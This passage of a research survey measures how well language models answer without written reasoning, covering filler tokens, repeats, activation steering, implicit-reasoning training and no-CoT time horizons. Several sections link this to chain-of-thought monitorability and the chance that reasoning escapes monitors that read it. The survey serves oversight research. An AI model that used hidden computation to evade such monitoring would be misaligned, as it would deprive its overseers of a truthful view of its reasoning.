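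If filler tokens help a model solve problems it failed before, a lack of layers can't be the whole reason it failed them. Either the model already had enough layers for the dependent steps, or the extra tokens let it use a method with fewer dependent steps, such as adding prices in pairs.

### Models that couldn't use filler

Early language models gained nothing from filler text. Wei and colleagues (2022) tried dots, which had no effect. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter chat model with strings of "...", up to the length of the longest of 100 reasoning samples for each question. Accuracy did not rise on any of eight multiple-choice tests and fell slightly on some.

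Filler could hardly have raised accuracy on seven of those tests, because even written steps added less than 5 points on them. The informative result is from AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, where written steps raised accuracy from 28% to 43% but filler didn't help there either.

To find out whether transformers are unable to use filler or just haven't learned to, Pfau and colleagues trained a small four-layer network on 3SUM. On lists of 12 items, it reached 100% accuracy with filler and 66% without, which is close to guessing, even though the version without filler trained five times as long.

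The network learned this only from suitable training data, in which half of the examples had the pair sums written out and the other half had dots in their place. A network trained only on the dot examples scored about 71% on somewhat longer lists, no better than one without filler. When the written examples solved the problem serially, so that later steps depended on earlier ones, the network failed to use the dots in eight runs out of nine. Ordinary written reasoning is mostly serial, so it was unclear whether a language model would learn to use filler from human text.

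### Claude Opus 4.5 and the counting test

In December 2025, Greenblatt reported that many recent models had learned to do this without special training. The experiments used 3,000 generated arithmetic expressions, each with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99, and 907 fairly easy competition problems. About 600 of the competition problems came from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle schools, and most of the rest came from little-known Hungarian contests. One problem is to count the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs.

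Greenblatt compiled the competition set because the better-known sets had leaked into the training data. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 80–90% of the problems in those sets directly, and it did as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones, which suggests it had memorized them.

In the filler condition, the prompt included a count from 1 to N after the problem and explained that the count would give the model extra space to process the problem. In the repeat condition, the prompt stated the problem several times in a row. Greenblatt could begin the reply with "Answer:" only for Anthropic's models. For the others, the word came at the end of the prompt, which is a weaker safeguard against written steps.

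These are the results for four of the models. The filler counted to 300 on the competition problems and to 100 on the arithmetic, and the repeat condition showed each problem 5 and 10 times:

| Model | Competition: plain | Filler | Repeats | Arithmetic: plain | Filler | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46–47% | 53.3% | 53.7% | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
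| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 18.4% | 19.1% | 15.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% |

The gain for Opus 4.5 is real, since a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a million tries. It is also small next to the gap. When Opus 4.5 could reason for up to 12,000 tokens, it solved 90.6% of the competition problems, so its gap was 45.4 points. Filler closed 5.8 of them:

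(51.0 − 45.2) ÷ (90.6 − 45.2) = 0.13

That leaves 87% of the gap open. Greenblatt doesn't give a score with reasoning for the arithmetic problems, but it can't be above 100%, so the 13 points that Opus 4.5 gained from repeats closed at least 24% of the gap on those problems.

Longer filler helped only slightly more. On the competition problems, counting to 30 gave 49.0%, counting to 300 gave 51.0%, and counting to 3,000 gave 50.2%. If Opus 4.5 lacked only room for parallel computation, a hundred times as much filler should have raised accuracy by more than about one point. Most of the remaining gap therefore probably comes from something filler can't supply, such as serial depth or stored results, though the model may also be bad at using long filler.

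Greenblatt also found that repeats raised the no-CoT time horizon by about 0.4 doublings for every model able to use them, so these models could directly answer problems that take people about 1.3 times as long.

Repeating a problem may help in a way that adding dots doesn't. The model processes the numbers in the first copy before it knows the question, but each position in a second copy can read the whole first copy. This access weakens the condition behind Chen and colleagues' proof about look-ups, so repeats may reduce the number of layers a problem needs. Weaker models such as Qwen3-235B gained from repeats but not from counting, which fits this explanation. Opus 4.5 gained almost equally from both.

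Both sets involve a lot of arithmetic, and Greenblatt can't tell whether filler helps with anything else. The gain could come entirely from better calculation, even on problems where a person would find the arithmetic the easy part.

### Is filler just a better prompt?

A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested that the filler might not give the model more room at all. It might only change the prompt in a way that makes a correct answer seem more expected. Greenblatt tested this by rewording the prompt for Opus 4.5 on the competition problems:

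| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% |
| Filler, described as extra space to process the problem | 51.1% |
| Filler, with no explanation | 50.4% |
| Filler, described as "distractor tokens" | 51.1% |
| Filler promised in the prompt but left out | 45.8% |

Describing the filler as a distraction made no difference. Promising filler without including any added only about five correct answers out of 907 problems, so the gain came from the filler tokens themselves.

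Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, repeated this with four-digit multiplication. Opus 4.5 scored 71.8% without filler, 80.7% with the word "pause" repeated many times after the question, and 80.8% when they removed the sentence explaining the filler. It scored only 73.4% when they moved the same filler in front of the question. A hint about what the tester expects should work about as well in either position, but extra room to work helps only after the question, because a model can't work on a question it hasn't read.

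In one experiment by Baherwani and colleagues, however, filler raised accuracy even though the model couldn't have used the filler positions to work on the question. Qwen3-235B, given multiplication problems without any solved examples, scored 57.3% without filler and 60.9% with it. When they blocked the filler positions from reading any of the earlier text, the model still scored 60.7%. They suggest that filler may change how the model distributes its attention.

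Filler can also disrupt a model's replies. Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on multiplication, but 0% with a list of animals as filler, because it wrote very long answers instead of short ones. A similar problem may explain why Gemini 3 Pro fell from 53% to 32% with filler on the arithmetic problems. Gemini can evidently use extra tokens, since repeats raised its score on the same problems and filler raised its score on the competition problems.

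Some reported gains from filler tokens probably have little to do with computation. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found that filler improved the accuracy of open models on MMLU and ARC by up to 12.4 points, with smaller models generally gaining more. The gaps Kurtulush measured on these tests were between 0 and 4.6 points, so the largest gain from filler exceeded the gains from written steps. The extra tokens seem more likely to have fixed a problem with the prompt than to have improved reasoning more than written steps do.

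Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, put long strings of slashes before the question, and six models gained between 0.3 and 2.6 points on MATH-500. They attribute the gains to a shift in first-layer activations that leaves fewer near zero. But Qwen-2.5-32B scored about 81% on these competition problems in their tests, so it was almost certainly writing steps. The slashes therefore raised chain-of-thought accuracy, which if anything widens the gap.

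Testers can also overstate the gains from filler by discarding replies that contain reasoning. When Baherwani and colleagues had Opus 4.5 write the filler itself, about 61% of its replies also contained reasoning. Discarding these left mostly easier arithmetic problems, on which the model scored 67.4%. When the researchers began each reply for the model, 0.3% of replies contained reasoning and accuracy was 57.0%. They couldn't begin replies for Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote out reasoning in about 90% of its replies, so its apparent rise from 61.7% to 91.7% is not a reliable measure of what filler adds.

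### What models compute at the filler positions

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) examined the internal activity of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, while they processed filler. Their most useful task here is a small system of equations, because each step depends on the one before. For example, if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? The model must compute 102, 81, 243 and 164 in order. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31.1% to 61.0% and Kimi K2's from 18.4% to 36.4%. DeepSeek V3's accuracy with written steps can't exceed 100%, so filler closed at least 43% of its gap on this task.

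To see why filler helps even with a serial problem, Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into the tokens they most resemble. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 went through the chain at the answer position, with the early values in lower layers and the later ones in higher layers. With 25 dots of filler, the same values appeared in the same order of layers, but spread over the dots. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

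So the chain fitted into the layers even without filler, and a shortage of depth wasn't the main reason for DeepSeek's errors. The spread suggests that errors may arise because a single position has to hold all the intermediate values at once and mixes them up. Brauer and colleagues don't test that explanation, and caution that their comparison is visual and covers only one task.

They tested whether the answer depends on the activations at the dots. They took pairs of problems with the same arithmetic but different intermediate values, and copied the activations at the dots from one problem into the other. The first problem's answer typically rose from about 236th to 15th in the second run's ranking of possible tokens. The copying changed the model's answer in 35% of pairs, but the model gave the first problem's answer only 6% of the time. The activations at the dots therefore carry information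 about the particular problem, which a change of prompt alone wouldn't explain, but the model also relies on other positions.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the task. Greenblatt found no reliable gain from filler for DeepSeek V3 on generated arithmetic, where its accuracy went from 16.7% to 18.0%. None of these newer tests used GSM8K, so they don't show how much filler would narrow its 50- or 60-point gaps.

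### Changing the activations

Mehrafarin and Konstas report a far larger gain. Over 25 tasks, they raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score with the direct prompt from 46% to 85%, above the 69% it scored with written steps. Qwen-2.5-7B went from 52% to 86%, compared with 77% with steps. They didn't retrain either model and changed only one internal state per question. If this brought out an ability the models already had, it would be the best evidence available for the elicitation view.

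Whether it does depends on how they chose the change. For each question, they went through these steps:

1. The model answered with written steps, and they stored its activations at a late layer for every token it wrote.
2. They ran the direct prompt once for each stored state, putting that state in place of the prompt's own last state, and compared the answer with the correct one.
3. They averaged the states that had led to the correct answer and subtracted half the average of the states that hadn't. The result is a direction in the space of activations.
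4. They turned the direct prompt's last state to point in that direction and let the model answer.

Llama's written solutions provided an average of 185 states per question, in effect 185 attempts at each. The directions were built from the about 17% of attempts that gave the right answer, so building them relied on the correct answers.

This matters because 22 of the 25 tasks have a fixed list of possible answers. If a question's answer is "True", any state that makes the model reply "True" counts as a success, whether or not the model worked anything out. The average of such states will push the model towards "True" again, so a direction built this way supplies the answer to the direct prompt without enabling the model to compute it.

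The results for Llama on individual tasks suggest that this happened:

| Task | Direct | With steps | Question's own direction | Average direction for the task | Tokens written with own direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions (true or false) | 58% | 84% | 100% | 54% | 3 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 0% | 66% | 82% | 48% | 55 |
| GSM8K | 9% | 85% | 86% | 32% | 39 |
| All 25 tasks | 46% | 69% | 85% | 46% | 19 |

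On the true-or-false task, the model got every question right in about three tokens, although its written reasoning had been wrong on 16% of them. When Mehrafarin and Konstas instead used the average of the states that had led to wrong answers, the model got only 7% right. Merely disrupting its reasoning would have left it at about 50%, so the direction probably carried the opposite answer, although unreadable replies would also count as wrong.

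If a direction made the model compute more carefully, it should also work on more than one question. When the researchers averaged the directions over a task and applied the average to the same questions, Llama's mean score was 46%, the same as with the direct prompt, and Qwen's fell slightly. Training a model to predict each question's direction from the direct prompt alone gave no gain either. The useful part of each direction seems to be specific to the question, as the answer is.

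The average direction did help on two exceptions, GSM8K and multistep arithmetic, but the model doesn't answer directly on these tasks. Given its own direction on a GSM8K problem about money, Llama wrote out "$21 + $50 = $71", and it averaged 39 tokens per problem. Its 86% is therefore a chain-of-thought score with very short steps, so it doesn't show that the gap closes without written steps. It may still show that most of the usual 179 tokens are unnecessary, but this is uncertain because the correct answers were used to help choose the directions.

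Mehrafarin and Konstas say the method shows that a suitable direction exists for most questions. They don't claim that it works on new questions, but they hope to train models to find the direction. If a model could predict the direction for a new question and then answer in a single token, that would be evidence of a hidden ability.

### Training a model to drop its steps

The largest genuine reduction of the gap on GSM8K comes from training. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) started with a model that had learned to write out its steps, then gradually removed the steps as they continued training, until the model went straight from the question to the answer. Mistral 7B got more than 50% of GSM8K right this way.

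Sprague and colleagues measured an ordinary Mistral 7B at 10.2% with direct answers and 59.2% with steps. The trained model's direct score is about four fifths of the way from the first score to the second. The comparison is rough because Deng and colleagues' training might also have raised the score with steps, which would leave a larger gap. But the network has the same 32 layers before and after training, so the architecture alone can't explain why an ordinary Mistral scores only 10% with direct answers.

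They also trained GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. Ordinary training on questions and answers failed beyond four digits. The network was therefore capable of the task, but it learned it only when training began with the written steps. This fits the idea that direct answers are limited mainly by what the layers have learned in training. Multiplication is a fairly easy case for a shallow network, though, because most of the products of individual digits don't depend on one another, and the model still gets a forward pass for each token of its answer.

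We can learn less from these results about the original models because, as Sheffield and colleagues point out, long training can create new abilities. The ordinary Mistral may have been unable to solve most of these problems directly, in which case its 49-point gap accurately measured its limits at that time.

Even after this kind of training, models can run out of layers. *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) probed for intermediate results inside models that had learned to leave out their written steps. Each result started to appear in the layers just after the previous one formed, consistent with the L/s formula. On five-step problems, the model worked through the first steps but had no layers left for the fourth and fifth.

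In models that were only prompted to skip the steps, by contrast, the paper found that the first and last values were detectable but the ones between them mostly weren't, and the final value appeared suddenly in the last layers. The paper concludes that conventional models don't reason step by step internally, even when their answers are right. That is probably no longer true of large models, since Brauer and colleagues could read the whole chain of values in DeepSeek V3 without special training or filler. It may still be true of the small models in which most researchers have measured the GSM8K gap.

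Training a model to use filler has been less successful than training it to drop steps. Baherwani and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Qwen3-235B. Reinforcement learning made the model strongly prefer certain kinds of filler, such as lists of colours and fruits, but neither method produced a gain from filler that persisted at test time.

Another approach removes the text but keeps the extra passes. Baherwani and colleagues describe a method by Hao and colleagues (2024) that feeds the model's last hidden state back in as its next input, without first turning it into a word. This adds serial depth, as written steps do. A high score from such a model would show that the steps don't need to be text, but it wouldn't be a direct-answer score, because the model still runs its layers many times before it answers.

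## How the two scores have moved since 2021

People often say that the gap has narrowed as language models have improved. On GSM8K it widened for the first three years. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues measured a gap of about 15 points on a model with 6 billion parameters. In 2022 Wei and colleagues measured 39 points on PaLM 540B, a Google model 90 times as large. By 2024, models close in size to the first of these had gaps of more than 60 points:

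| Model | Year | Direct | With steps | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 6B, fine-tuned | 2021 | 5.2% | 20.6% | 15.4 |
| PaLM 540B | 2022 | 17.9% | 56.9% | 39.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 10.2% | 59.2% | 49.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 18.5% | 85.4% | 66.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2024 | 23.1% | 91.1% | 68.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 2024 | 39.9% | 93.8% | 53.9 |

The Mistral and Llama scores come from Sprague and colleagues, and the Qwen scores from Kurtulush. The four studies pose the question differently, which can change the gap by ten or fifteen points, but the gap grew by more than fifty.

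The change in the gap is the change in one score minus the change in the other:

change in gap = change in chain-of-thought accuracy − change in direct-answer accuracy

Between the 6-billion-parameter model of 2021 and Qwen-2.5-7B, chain-of-thought accuracy rose by 70.5 points and direct-answer accuracy by 17.9, so the gap grew by 52.6 points. Qwen-2.5-7B answers more problems correctly without written steps than PaLM 540B did, with less than a seventieth of the parameters. Writing out the steps removed 16% of the 2021 model's direct-answer errors and 88% of Qwen's.

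The gap couldn't keep widening for long, because chain-of-thought accuracy was already close to its ceiling by 2024. The larger Qwen model scores only 2.7 points higher than the smaller one with chain of thought, but 16.8 points higher when answering directly. From there, nearly every further gain in direct-answer accuracy reduces the gap by the same amount.

### Grade-school problems after 2024

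GSM8K is not much use as a record from this point on, because direct-answer scores on it are scarce for models from 2025 and 2026. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra seem to have none, and Kimi-K2.5's is the 2% that probably reflects unusable replies.

*Answer First, Reason Later* reports a more believable figure, for a diffusion language model on 247 GSM8K questions. The model scored 45.7% with direct answers. With steps, it scored 77.7% when it could fill in the reply in any order, and 84.6% or 84.2% under two methods that limit how far ahead of its reasoning it can write. The gap was therefore 32 or about 39 points, depending on how the model generated its text. These figures aren't closely comparable with those in the table, because a diffusion model can refine even a short answer over several passes.

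For the strongest models, the nearest substitute is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems written to match GSM8K in style and difficulty, to test whether models had memorised the older benchmark. GPT-6 Astra scored 97% when answering directly, so its gap was at most 3 points. GPT-5.5 scored 84% directly, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, so its gap was at most 16 points.

GPT-5.5 answered each question eight times with reasoning switched off, while Astra answered once, under a system prompt that told it to work in "immediate-recall mode" and give the answer as its first token. The testers don't think these differences affected the results much. Even if the new prompt added several points, the difference from 2024 is large. Qwen-2.5-32B scored about 30% that year when answering directly on GSM-Symbolic, the version of GSM8K with new names and numbers.

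On grade-school problems, the gap almost disappeared in frontier models within about two years because direct answers improved. The gaps for the small open models in the table haven't changed, and researchers still use those models, so a 2026 paper can report a gap of 68 points without contradicting the result for Astra.

### Ordinary prompts that now produce steps

Some of the belief that the gap is closing comes from a different comparison, between prompting for steps and using an ordinary prompt that doesn't mention them. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) ran this comparison on logic questions with models from December 2023, August 2024 and June 2025. With the ordinary prompt, the 2023 models usually just wrote "True" or "False". They had the lowest accuracy in that condition, and instructions or examples that encouraged reasoning improved it.

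Telling the model to reason step by step made much less difference to both accuracy and reply length for GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The reasoning models among them wrote more than a thousand tokens in most conditions. Because these models write steps whether or not the prompt asks for them, the shrinking difference between the two prompts doesn't show how large the gap between direct-answer and chain-of-thought accuracy is.

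### Direct answers to new arithmetic problems

Generated arithmetic gives a longer record of direct answers, with less risk that a model has seen the problems before. The table has the scores from *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, without filler or repeats, on expressions with five to seven operations:

| Model | Released | Direct-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 6.7% |
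| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 43.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 25.0% |

Three of these models came out in the same month, and the best scored more than three times as high as the worst. With about 600 problems per model, chance could account for differences of three or four points, far less than that gap. GPT-5.1 did no better than GPT-4.1 had seven months earlier. OpenAI's models gained about five points in the more than two and a half years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, then nine more within a month.

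Scores vary as much within one company. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model from autumn 2025, scored 12.5%, against 36.8% for the medium-sized Sonnet 4.5. A trend line through the best model of each year would rise steeply, while one through OpenAI's models would be nearly flat until the end of 2025, so how much models have improved at direct answers depends a great deal on which models are counted.

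These scores can't be used to calculate a gap because Greenblatt didn't test the same expressions with reasoning. A gap can be calculated for the competition problems, and Opus 4.5's was still 45 points at the end of 2025. By then, the gap on grade-school problems was probably much smaller for a model of that strength.

The record for competition maths also runs on into 2026. The suite that the testers used for GPT-6 Astra includes 897 competition problems under the name "ryan_math". These are almost certainly the 907 problems that Greenblatt, whose first name is Ryan, had collected, less the ten that served as examples in the prompt. If so, OpenAI's models have the following direct scores on one set:

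| Model | Direct-answer accuracy on competition problems |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77% |

Astra's gap on these problems can be at most 23 points, half of Opus 4.5's. Filler raises Astra's direct score by up to 12 points, to about 89%, close to the 90.6% that Opus 4.5 scored with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

This record's weak point is contamination. Greenblatt keeps the problems private so that companies won't train on them, but suspects that most were already in the models' training data, probably without the answers next to them. Newer models may have been trained on more of them. The rise from 39% to 77% looks too large for that to be the main explanation, especially as Astra also improved on GPT-5.5 in tasks whose answers a model could hardly have memorised. On a test that requires a chain of look-ups,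 for example, GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra scored 100%.

### From points to minutes

By 2025 the gap on a fixed set of problems had become an awkward way to follow progress, because scores on easy sets were near the ceiling and harder sets had an arbitrary mix of difficulty. It was also hard to tell from a score of 45% on competition maths what kind of problem the model could solve without writing out its reasoning, so researchers started to express direct-answer ability as the time humans take to solve the same problems.

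Greenblatt adapted a method that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had developed for long tasks. The first step is to give every problem a human solving time. Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate the median number of minutes a typical AIME qualifier would need. The AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and its qualifiers are secondary-school students who did well in an earlier contest. The tested model then answers each problem directly, and a logistic curve relates its success rate to the human time. One way to write the curve is

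P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

where P(t) is the chance that the model is right on a problem that takes people t minutes, s sets how steeply the chance falls, and h is the no-CoT time horizon. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the chance is one half.

People who quote a horizon tend to overlook how much the steepness of the curve matters. One of the fits for GPT-6 Astra has a steepness of about 0.55. On that curve, a model gets 22% of problems right when they take people ten times as long as its horizon, and 78% right when they take a tenth as long. To get 80% right, it needs problems that take about a twelfth as long as the horizon. The horizon is the length at which the model gets half the problems right, so a model with a horizon of 20 minutes will still fail some problems that take a student one minute.

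The gentle slope is weak evidence against a fixed limit on dependent steps, because the time a person takes to solve a problem doesn't measure how many steps it has. A student may spend ten minutes looking for an idea and then need only two calculations, while a one-minute problem may take six calculations in a row.

### About 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5

Greenblatt estimated the horizon of Opus 4.5 at about 3.5 minutes in December 2025. This is consistent with the raw results, in which Opus 4.5 got about half of the problems estimated to take three to four minutes right when answering directly, with each problem stated five times in the prompt. For example, it correctly found the area of an isosceles trapezoid from its legs, diagonals and longer base, but failed to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11. Repeating the problem lengthens the horizon about 1.3 times,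 so it would be nearer to 2.7 minutes without the repeats.

The main caveat is that a language model, Opus 4.5, estimated the human times. If its estimates are twice the true times, every horizon will be twice as long as it should be, though the ratio between two models' horizons will stay the same. A subtler problem is that Opus 4.5 was also tested on the problems it rated. If it tends to give short times to the problems it finds easy, its success rate will fall smoothly with estimated time even if real students would rank the problems' difficulty quite differently.

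Greenblatt found a smooth relationship between estimated time and success, including in the American and Hungarian contest problems separately. That is good evidence that Opus 4.5 hadn't memorised the problems, but much weaker evidence that the time estimates are accurate.

This measure also cannot be extended back to the weak models at the start of the GSM8K record. Greenblatt considers the ratings unreliable below half a minute and had few problems that short, so GPT-3.5, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Haiku 3.5 have no meaningful horizon on this problem set.

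### GPT-6 Astra runs off the scale

*Think Fast*, a 2026 paper, estimated time horizons from a wider range of tasks, including puzzles, code and science questions as well as maths. It put GPT-5.5's horizon at 3.0 minutes, with a 95% interval from under one minute to about an hour. In September 2026 the same team tested GPT-6 Astra and again hit a ceiling, with Astra scoring at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks (*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*).

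A logistic curve can't be fitted reliably without failures as well as successes to locate its midpoint. Astra had too few failures on the 31 short-answer benchmarks, and the fit put its horizon at 2.5 hours, with an interval that extended beyond the longest tasks in the suite. The estimate from GSM1k alone is even less reliable, since two methods of calculating it from the same 1,205 answers give 6.5 minutes and 2.7 hours.

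To correct the estimate, the team added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This reduced the estimate from 2.5 hours to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. They settled on a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes.

A reader objected that the assumption wasn't justified, since the original curve predicted something else. The team replied that Astra already fails many much shorter puzzles, scoring 15% on KenKen number puzzles and 31% on sudoku, so some long tasks would surely defeat it. That seems right, but it doesn't show how many such tasks to add. In the team's check, the median estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours, depending on the number and length of the imaginary benchmarks. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly perfected gave about 9 minutes, which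 is probably too low because it removes the tasks Astra does best.

Astra got 23% of the competition maths problems wrong, so estimating its horizon on them doesn't require the imaginary benchmarks. The median estimate from this set alone is 24 minutes, with an interval from 17 to 41. The simple fit gives 15 minutes, which is outside that interval, so even here the figure is probably reliable only to within a factor of two.

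### The AI Security Institute's result for maths

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, has measured the same thing separately. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on the institute's tests, and the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 gives the maths result in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest problems that any earlier model in the tests could solve.

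Both numbers are estimates of difficulty, and the news report doesn't give the success rate behind them or a margin of error. The institute had earlier put Astra at 30 minutes on maths, a figure that the *Think Fast* team cited in September as being in line with its own. These are the estimates side by side:

| Model | Estimated horizon | Problems | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 3.5 minutes | Competition maths | Greenblatt |
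| GPT-5.5 | 3.0 minutes (0.84 to 62) | Mixed tasks | *Think Fast* |
| Best model before GPT-6 Astra | about 6 minutes | Maths | AI Security Institute, in 凤凰网科技 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 to 40 minutes | Mixed tasks, some imaginary | *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 minutes (17 to 41) | Competition maths | *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 40 minutes | Maths | AI Security Institute, in 凤凰网科技 |

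The absolute figures in the column aren't safely comparable, because they come from different problems and different estimates of human time. The ratios are more trustworthy, because within one study most errors in the human times affect both models. The increase from 6 minutes to 40 is a factor of 6.7, or about 2.7 doublings. The increase from 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 24 for Astra, probably on the same set, is a factor of 6.9. This second ratio mixes two studies and slightly understates the change, because Opus 4.5 benefited from repeats.

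The increase was also much faster than *Think Fast* had forecast. The paper used data up to April 2026, and its median forecast was that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra's probable range already included 30 minutes in September 2026.

Even as a model's horizon lengthens, the gap remains large on some problems. A model directly answers half of the problems at its horizon, so if it solves nearly all of them with written steps, its gap on them is close to 50 points. For Opus 4.5, those were problems of three or four minutes. With a horizon between 24 and 40 minutes and a steepness of 0.55, the formula predicts that GPT-6 Astra would directly answer 74% to 79% of three- to four-minute problems, close to the 77% it scored on the competition set. The match may be partly luck, because the steepness comes from a mixture of tasks.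 By this estimate, Astra's gap on those problems is at most about 25 points, and the 50-point gap has moved to problems that take a good student around half an hour.

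## What explains the change in the gap

Four things could explain why the gap has shrunk on easy problems in the strongest models. Newer models may compute more before they write. Chain-of-thought accuracy may be near its maximum, so any progress on direct answers narrows the gap. Models may have memorized the answers to well-known test problems. And some testers may no longer be measuring what researchers measured in 2021, because a prompt that used to get only an answer now gets written steps.

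More than one of these explanations can be true. If models compute more internally, their written reasoning is a less complete record of how they reach an answer. If only the replies to an old prompt have changed, the models may be no better than before at answering without written reasoning.

### Better prediction of text

Companies build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and the result is the base model. Further training then teaches it to follow instructions or to reason at length. *Perplexity* measures how well the base model predicts text that it didn't train on. For each of the N tokens in a passage, the tester records the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

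perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

If a model gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product of their inverses is 2 × 4 × 8 = 64, and the perplexity is the cube root, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats perplexity as equivalent to cross-entropy loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity and the quantity that pretraining reduces. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also describes pretraining as building a compressor, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits.

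OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that lower base-model perplexity and some architecture changes improve reasoning without written steps. It uses this ability as one of two indicators of how hard it is to oversee a model by reading its reasoning, and calls both imperfect. The other indicator, how well a model can control what its written reasoning contains, doesn't affect the gap.

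draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects similar evidence and reports a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and the finished model's ability to work without steps. The post goes further and says that improving perplexity reliably increases this ability. A correlation alone can't establish that, because companies usually change the size, the data and the architecture of a model together.

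Pretraining could plausibly lower perplexity and raise direct-answer accuracy together, though, because ordinary text often gives a result without the working. To predict the "72" in "tickets were £12 each, so the six of us paid £72", a model has to multiply within one forward pass. Each such token is in effect a small direct-answer problem, so a model that gets better at predicting these tokens should also get better at answering directly.

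But only a small share of tokens are like this. A model can also lower its perplexity by learning more names and dates, which won't help it with word problems, so two models with the same perplexity may give direct answers of quite different quality.

### OpenAI's record from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2

Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures for a series of models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Perplexity began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 is very large.

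Direct-answer accuracy barely improved while perplexity was flat, then rose sharply once perplexity started to fall. On Greenblatt's generated arithmetic, accuracy rose by five points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. On the competition problems, it rose from 27% for GPT-5.2 to 77% for GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-5.2 scored nine points higher on the arithmetic problems than GPT-5.1 had a month earlier. It was also the first OpenAI model in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* to do better on these problems when the prompt repeated them. If its perplexity was close to GPT-4's, something else must have raised its direct score, perhaps a change in architecture or post-training.

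The flat stretch may also be partly a measurement error. Perplexity depends on how a model's tokenizer divides a passage into tokens. Suppose two models each compress the same passage to 200 bits. If the first model's tokenizer divides the passage into 100 tokens, the model needs 2 bits per token, for a perplexity of 2² = 4. If the second model's tokenizer divides it into 80 tokens, the model needs 2.5 bits per token, for a perplexity of 2^2.5, or about 5.7. The second model looks worse although it predicts the passage equally well.

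OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for the change. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so uncorrected figures would hide some progress. OpenAI also concedes that it measured perplexity on a small amount of text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact, which the blog describes as doubtful but possible.

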